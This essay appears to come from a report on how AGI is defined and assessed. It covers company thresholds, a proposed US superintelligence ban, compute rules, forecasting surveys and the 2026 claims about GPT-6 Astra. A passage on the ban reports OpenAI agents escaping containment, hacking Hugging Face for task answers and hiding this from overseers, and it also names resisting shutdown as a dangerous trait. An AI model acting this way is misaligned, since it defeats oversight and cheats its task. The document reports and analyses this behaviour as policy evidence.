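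A sealed forecast would partly solve this problem. Anthropic could give METR dated predictions with the reasoning behind them, and METR could publish them a year or two later alongside the results. Readers still could not check a verdict when Anthropic announced it, but they would learn how far to trust the next one.

METR can criticise Anthropic's conclusions, but Anthropic decides whether to accept the criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey had a small sample and imprecise questions.

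It is also hard to say which verdict would have served Anthropic's interests. Meeting the threshold brings extra safety work and scrutiny, which gives the company a reason to delay declaring it met. But rapid progress can attract investors, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk. The risk of lawsuits may explain why the verdict appeared in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

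Under the policy, Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, carrying out ambitious security research and testing its models systematically for misalignment. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

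### A proposed ban on superintelligence

A law could take the decision away from the companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its definition of superintelligence, which a system can meet in either of two ways:

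- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes the sponsors, who give subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability. Their summary also names unauthorised cyberattacks and describes a new federal agency that would supervise the removal of such abilities. Advanced AI development would stop until the agency had set its rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

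Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, but the first part of this definition requires only that a system match it. A system that only just reached DeepMind's Competent AGI level could therefore count as superintelligence. Sanders's office, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, described the ban as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher standard.

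The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and the wording makes this a reasonable concern. The sponsors' definition does not specify which people to compare a system with, how many tasks it must do, or how well. A prosecutor could cite GPT-5.5's high score on GDPval's work tasks, and a defence lawyer could cite the low scores of even stronger models on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, so they could strike down the ban because of these omissions.

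The second part would be even harder to apply, because no safe test could have a system try to overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer the ability from narrower ones, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and experts could disagree about how many of these were enough. The precursor traits are easier to test in an isolated environment, where evaluators can tell a model to shut down and see whether it interferes.

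The sponsors want to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They cite a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

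Casar said that some models were already too powerful to control properly. If he is right, the bill is partly meant to cover existing systems. The incident is good evidence for restricting systems that evade control, but much weaker evidence for the first part of the definition. A system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still shut down when told to, and a much less general system could resist shutdown.

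### Counting computation instead

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers), whether or not the model matches human ability. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, among other duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2025, uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and neither law defines AGI.

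Developers can estimate the computation in advance. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) on every token, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Two engineers with the same records should reach nearly the same answer. They would be much less likely to agree on whether a model can handle "a broad range of domains or tasks".

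But the EU threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. A badly designed training run can pass the threshold and produce a poor model. Better methods can also bring a capable model below it. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years by one that needs only about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The newer model would fall below the threshold even though it was just as dangerous.

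Training computation also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o3, for instance, did better on the first set of ARC puzzles when it used more computing power to answer. That extra computation came after training, so it would not count toward the threshold.

The EU law deals with some of these weaknesses by treating the number as a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose the risks in question, and the European Commission can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. Like Anthropic's "or expect", this allows action in advance, but a planned training run is far easier to check than a forecast of scientific progress.

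### Who judges, and who can object

The AGI clause has two rows in this table because the judge changed in October 2025.

| Case | Judge | Evidence the judge sees | Judge's interest | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, original terms | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's own systems and data | Release from Microsoft's licences | Probably a lawsuit |
| AGI clause, October 2025 terms | Expert panel, once OpenAI declares AGI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
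| Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic | All its data and forecasts | Mixed | Public criticism |
| Proposed US ban | Federal agency and courts | Monitoring throughout development | No direct financial stake | Courts |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Developers' records and its own evaluations | No direct financial stake | Request for reassessment, then EU courts |

The companies have the best evidence for their decisions but the weakest safeguards against self-interest. A public agency has less to gain from either verdict, but it depends on developers for much of its information and may be slow to understand it. Aguilera Briones argues that governments need the capacity to contest, certify and revise somebody else's definition, and calls this "definitional sovereignty". METR can contest Anthropic's verdict, but it cannot certify a different one or rewrite the policy.

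An appeal is useful only if there is something specific to dispute. A developer who believes that officials have overcounted its training computation can produce the records, but someone who believes that Anthropic's expectations are too high or too low has no published forecast to challenge. Anyone contesting a panel's rejection of an AGI declaration would have had the same problem if the panel had not given its criteria.

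Precise triggers can be gamed. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid the EU's presumption, then improve the model with a better harness. A company with a profit threshold could move income into a different year. People can also exploit a broad definition by arguing for whichever reading suits them, but they have to persuade a judge.

How precise a definition should be depends on the harm a mistake would do. In a contract, either side can lose billions through an unexpected verdict, and both can protect themselves by agreeing on dates, so Microsoft and OpenAI were right to choose precision. A criminal ban also needs a line that people can identify before they cross it. Some vagueness is easier to justify in a safety rule, because missing a dangerous model that falls just below a numerical threshold is worse than conducting an unnecessary review.

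For safety, the most practical approach is to let a precise trigger start a review and a broader standard decide the outcome. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold, or shows a precursor trait in a test, could be required to give independent evaluators its data and forecasts. The evaluators would apply published criteria and give reasons that the developer could challenge. They would also need the power to review models below the threshold, or developers could avoid scrutiny by building smaller ones.

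## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, two questions about nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked random subsets of them about two milestones:

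- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each one, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

Respondents to both questions were told to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being allowed to serve on a jury. They estimated when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them.

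| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 percent chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. The first survey in the series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a gap, with researchers expecting HLMI in about 45 years but full automation in 122.

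Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder, which a survey could test by putting the same list of jobs before both questions. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question said "occupation", or forecast adoption despite the instructions.

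The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The others gave its chance of existing within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. HLMI reached a 50 percent chance of existing after 17 years in the forecasts of people who gave years, and after 34 years in the forecasts of people who gave chances.

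Two of the answers contradict each other. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, about three years longer than they expected it to take to do every task. AI solved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

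In an earlier survey, raising the pass mark from 90 to 99 percent of tasks doubled the median forecast from 25 to 50 years. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to automate 90 percent of these tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years.

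News reports and summaries usually leave this uncertainty out. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people had reported the HLMI dates far more widely than the dates for full automation. It proposes combining the answers to both questions into one estimate. That makes sense if both questions describe the same event, but a reader who sees only the combined date can't tell that the two wordings produced answers decades apart.

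### What newer surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by how people performed in 2025.
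- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is much more specific than the HLMI wording because it fixes the reference group, the pass mark and the cost. But the panel forecast when such a system would exist only indirectly. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

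The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree this century and, if it did, a date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a date of 2047. These dates are close to the 2047 forecast for HLMI, but they leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the 50 percent point at around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

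The institute's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, since it excludes physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person. Its panel also answered after more than two years of rapid progress. The panel's later date is therefore surprising, and it suggests that who answers and how the question is asked can matter as much as the definition. The standard is also unclear, because a footnote in the same article describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder to meet than the 90th percentile.

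AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for another version of HLMI, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Its participants were a different group, with what the project calls "fairly aggressive" expectations, so the wording alone doesn't explain why their date is so much earlier.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two popular questions about AGI with written resolution criteria, the conditions that decide when and how a question is settled. The first, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to meet four criteria. An early copy, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), says the question was asked because expert surveys had produced very wide ranges of dates. It also says that a typical college-educated person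 could easily meet all four criteria, but it doesn't explain why each was chosen, so this table gives their likely purposes.

| Criterion | Likely purpose | How it aged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently pass a Turing test that meets the standard for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Conversation | The competition last ran in 2019 |
| Score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd schemas | Common sense | Language models beat the original schemas without showing common sense |
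| Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Reasoning and reading diagrams | Developers rarely reveal their training data |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play | Learning by exploration | A model may have read guides to the game |

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game, a requirement meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs. But *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* points out that a developer could train one existing model further on just these tasks. That model would then do all of them and could talk about them, without being good at much else.

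The training rule is now the most outdated part of the definition. A model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen more than ten copies of the SAT, the main American college admission test, which would make it fail the criterion however good it was at mathematics. Outsiders usually couldn't check how many copies it had seen. Later versions of the question omit the limit.

The Turing test criterion caused a different problem because the Loebner rules did not specify how skilled the judges had to be. Metaculus administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked Winograd questions, and decided that the test had to be adversarial, with judges actively trying to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considered this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only one that involves an opponent.

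By February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. The question was still open in July. It can resolve through a public demonstration or a credible statement by a developer that its system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote.

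The median forecast moved later between February 2025 and July 2026, even though AI improved enormously during that time. In February 2025, the median date was in 2026. In October 2025, it was 17 October 2027 on Anthony's (2020) question page. In July 2026, it was 3 September 2027, and Metaculus gave a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029. Forecasters were probably predicting when somebody would test AI on an old video game and hold a discontinued contest, and whether the judges would accept the result, as much as when AI would have the required abilities.

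The second question sets a higher standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, lists its four criteria:

- reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio
- assembling a detailed model Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions when given a suitable robot body
- averaging at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions by Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75 percent in every subject
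- solving at least 90 percent of interview-level problems on the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt

These criteria cover conversation, physical skill, knowledge and programming, and only "some humans" need to be able to meet them. The model car requirement makes the question stricter than most cognitive definitions, which leave out physical skills.

A February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* omits the 75 percent minimum. The exam set has 57 subjects, so a system that scored 95 percent in 50 of them and 60 percent in the other seven would average 90.7 percent. It would pass under the February wording but fail under Manifold's. The exam questions and programming problems have also been public for years, so contamination is likely.

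The estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was June 2033 in October 2025, November 2030 in July 2026, and 29 April 2030 on 5 December 2026. From October 2025 to July 2026, the gap between the estimates for the weak and general AI questions shrank from nearly six years to about three.

Even the stricter question may not capture what people mean by AGI. In a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders estimated a 76 percent chance that the first system to meet the criteria would not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The creator worried that a rigid system that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might pass.

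### Bets as definitions

People who bet on AGI have to agree on what would count, and they have a reason to look for loopholes before they sign. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser's $10,000 goes to charity. Their rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), require three judges to interview the machine and three people for two hours each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

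The language models that have passed shorter Turing tests have not met these conditions. The longer interviews make the test harder, but it has only three judges. If a program has a 30 percent chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, it has about a 22 percent chance of fooling at least two. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, though more judges would be a better safeguard.

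Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose breadth instead. Their bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), covers ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes without inventing anything.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
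4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
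9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A system must complete eight tasks to pass, but only seven can be done without prize-winning work, so a system that did all seven would still fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a fair criticism of the bet as a definition, since almost no person could complete eight. It is a weaker objection to Marcus and Brundage's own claim, because completing eight tasks can be strong evidence of general intelligence even if a system could be generally intelligent without doing so.

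A panel of judges decides how many of the tasks AI has completed, and it doesn't have to decide until after the end of 2027. The evidence in AI's favour is clearest for the last task. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that another of its models had found. But the task requires AI to handle "any proof", so the judges would need to test it on a random sample from the literature. AI's recent mathematical discoveries are also good candidates for the ninth task, if the judges accept mathematics as science. For the books and screenplays, the judges would have to agree on what deserves a prize without the prize committees' verdict.

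### Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI"

According to Frontier Voices, Legg has the longest-standing forecast of AGI by a prominent researcher, which he first made in 2009, when he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50 percent. He repeated it in December 2025 on a Google DeepMind podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, using the term "minimal AGI". On 25 November 2026 he put the chance before 2028 at more than 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

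Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder, Legg distinguishes it from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

Legg's wording has varied. His description of AGI on the Dwarkesh Podcast was almost the same, but added "possibly more". Marcus quotes a later version, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can usually do, and accuses Legg of moving the goalposts. The later version requires the machine to beat a typical person, but "virtually" allows it a few failures. Minimal AGI is closer to the podcast version, so the evidence that Legg has steadily made his standard easier is weak.

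Legg proposes a test for whether a system is AGI. Testers would first give the system a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with full access to the system would spend months looking for a weakness. The system would count as AGI if they found none.

Repeatedly failing a cognitive task that most adults can do would clearly count against a system. Before declaring that a system had passed, testers would have to decide how many teams would search for such failures, for how long, and whether one obscure failure was enough to disqualify it. They would also have to decide whether AGI dates from when the developer finished the system or from when the search ended. With a six-month search, a system finished in September 2027 would pass in March 2028, and the choice of date would determine whether Legg's forecast was right.

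### Does vagueness matter only near the end?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AGI is far off, these ideas seem close enough to treat as one target, but the differences between them look large as it gets nearer. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued similarly in 2026 that a vague target causes trouble only when we reach it.

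The Metaculus questions mostly support this. In 2020 few people needed to know exactly how a contest would judge conversation, because no system was close to meeting all the criteria. By 2026, people could disagree about whether AI had met three of the four. Legg's forecast also becomes harder to score as the deadline approaches, because a search lasting a few months matters little to a prediction made in 2009 but could determine whether one made in November 2026 is correct.

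In 2016 AGI seemed decades away by any definition, but the expected date in surveys still changed by more than 70 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". This vagueness was harmless for researchers who needed only a general direction for their work. People who needed a date, such as a student choosing a career or a government planning pensions, would have made different plans depending on which one they read.

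### Smaller milestones

Forecasters now often ask about several smaller milestones as well as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, predicted when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, using METR's measure of time horizons. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

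Such forecasts can soon be shown wrong, which gives forecasters a chance to learn from their mistakes that a question about AGI in 2050 does not. The panel also predicted the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, with a median of 3.4 hours among the experts. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

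The AI Futures Project asks people to forecast benchmarks, company revenue and public attention, and scores the answers each year. The forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, but they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public concern. People can therefore predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about its effects.

Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late did about equally well on these questions for 2025, so good short-term predictions are little help in deciding whose AGI date to trust. Milestones on which the two groups disagree would be more informative, such as the share of complete freelance projects that AI will be able to finish two years from now.

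## Has any system already reached AGI?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", but neither he nor Brockman named a test that Astra had passed.

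### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's claim was less definite than the headlines. He told reporters "I think we're there", but said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Before the launch, he had predicted in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

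Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, treats Brockman's claim about an AGI era as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of later phones, and Astra might begin an AGI era in the same way. On this reading, Brockman could be right about the era even if Astra is not AGI, but nobody could check the claim for years.

Others at OpenAI were more reserved. Days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called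 for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

Huang did not hedge in his reply to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". TechSpot adds that Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He may be right, but his statement is not independent evidence, because Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

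The Next Web links Brockman's claim to OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and mistakenly attributes that wording to the company's charter. Even if Brockman had that description in mind, it doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, or at which tasks.

### The AGI Society's reply

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed since 1950. These include Turing's imitation game, the coffee and robot student tests, Nilsson's employment test, DeepMind's levels, and Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks. They also include less well-known tests, such as the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Another, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, places a system in a series of computer-generated environments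 and adapts to the system's speed and ability.

Astra had been tested directly on ARC-AGI-3, but for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test the AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed components of general intelligence. Results from related models are a reasonable guide to how Astra might do on a test, but they can't establish that it passed.

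OpenAI had published many scores for Astra besides its near-perfect one on FrontierMath. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. None of these tests has a pass mark for AGI, but Astra failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks, so it clearly has room to improve at using computers.

### Famous proofs and failed errands

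Much of the best evidence for AGI in 2026 comes from mathematics, though from several different systems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and says he guided the approach until Claude moved ahead of him near the end. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

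An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Axios also credits Astra with a more modest achievement, helping to improve a known result on the gaps between prime numbers.

These results leave little doubt that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level. They don't show that any single system is general, because nobody has shown that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof can run an office, or that Astra could have found the proof. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model on other tasks. In the Riemann case, a human expert chose the problem and steered part of the work, so that proof is better evidence of mathematical ability than of autonomy.

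The record on ordinary work is much weaker. In November, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's employee standard on any of its tasks. Reliability is a large part of the problem. Huxiu reports that the length of task Astra can handle alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. Many jobs require people to be right far more than 80 percent of the time. If success declines along the kind of curve METR fits to its data, Astra would succeed 95 percent of the time only on tasks that take people about five minutes, though this is a rough estimate because it extrapolates well beyond the two reported figures.

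Lasting memory is another weakness. ARC Prize observed that Astra, while playing the games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, wrote down their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. But Huxiu notes that Astra discards the notation after use and cannot build on it in later tasks, whereas a person would probably keep a useful shorthand.

Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran alone. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without considering the consequences, and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. The shop must have opened months before Astra's release, so its losses are evidence about an earlier system. One shop is also a tiny sample, and human owners lose money on new shops too.

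### A verdict for each definition

This table shows how the best publicly available systems measure up against each definition as of early December 2026. "Not tested" means that nobody has published the evaluation the definition requires.

| Definition | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig propose | Met since 2023 | Whether skill matters as well as breadth |
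| Turing's imitation game | Met by older models, mostly in short games | How long the game lasts and how hard the interrogators probe |
| Competent AGI on DeepMind's levels | Not tested | Which tasks, and what share a system must pass |
| A score of 100 on ten mental abilities | GPT-5 failed; no published score for newer models | Whether saved notes count as memory |
| DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties | Not tested | Which tasks represent each faculty, and the pass mark |
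| The Legg–Hutter score | Nobody can calculate it exactly | The reference machine and the threshold |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people | Met on short games; not tested on skills that take years | The harness and the range of skills |
| OpenAI's charter | Fails on current evidence | Whether "work" means separate tasks or whole jobs |
| Nilsson's employment test | Fails | Which jobs, and how many of them |
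| Suleyman's $1 million test | Not tested under fixed rules | The deadline and the number of attempts |
| Every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | Fails | Whether physical tasks count, though it fails either way |
| Beating a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Fails | Whether the standard is the 90th percentile or the top human |
| Level 5 on all nine OECD scales | Failed in 2024; no newer ratings | Whether one system must reach every level |
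| Legg's minimal AGI | Probably fails | How obscure a disqualifying failure can be |
| Metaculus's general AI question | Unresolved | How hard the judges try to expose the machine |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | The judges have yet to decide | What counts as prize-quality work |
| The first part of the proposed US ban on superintelligence | Arguably met | Which people, and how many tasks |

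The verdict on OpenAI's charter is the most relevant to Brockman's claim, and it is fairly secure. Models do well on separate work tasks, but even the best one tested in July failed most whole freelance projects. The charter also covers physical work, which a chatbot cannot do. At the launch, OpenAI advertised Astra's "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the results. The omission doesn't mean that Astra did badly, but results on economic work are the kind of evidence needed to judge it against the charter.

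Researchers could fill some of the gaps quickly. *A Definition of AGI* describes tasks for all ten of its abilities, so graders could score this year's models without waiting for a new benchmark. A result for memory would be especially useful, since GPT-5 got zero for storing memories and newer systems often save notes. Determining whether any system has reached Competent AGI would take much longer, because somebody first has to choose the tasks and test skilled adults on them.

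Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't show that it hasn't, because people who use different definitions can disagree about a system even when they agree on every fact about it. Huxiu does treat the disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived, arguing that the dispute would end if a system had really crossed the threshold. But it would end only if a system met the most demanding definition that anyone still used.

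### The case that AGI has arrived

Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the arrival of large language models. He and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here because the models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2026 comment in Nature.

One objection is that a language model is a specialist too, trained to predict the next word just as a chess program is trained to win at chess. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting words is different because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

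People don't fit this theory well. Brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words without affecting their ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so human language is separate from much of human thought. Agüera y Arcas answers that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models, and that these models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

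This is a good explanation of why language models are so broad, but it doesn't settle how well a system must perform across that breadth. Morris and colleagues raised the same objection to the 2023 argument. Today's models perform much better, but anyone who accepts that argument should date AGI to 2023 at the latest, not to Astra.

The consultancy Forrester reaches a similar verdict, saying that Astra meets a definition of AGI the firm published 13 months earlier. It places Astra at "barely competent", the first of four stages. The early publication makes the verdict more credible, because Forrester could not have fitted the definition to Astra's results. But Forrester also advises companies on what to do about AGI, so like Nvidia it can profit from the announcement.

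### The case that it has not

Gary Marcus, often the harshest critic of language models, called Astra "pretty impressive" in a first reaction quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, and said multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules, and he felt vindicated that Astra did so. But he answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks that he and Brundage had chosen in 2024. The two responses are consistent, because Astra could be a real advance and still fall short of a standard set two years earlier.

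Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. If AGI means matching people, his first point comes close to conceding that Astra qualifies, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be AGI by almost any definition. His objection therefore depends on creativity, which he judged by impression rather than with a test.

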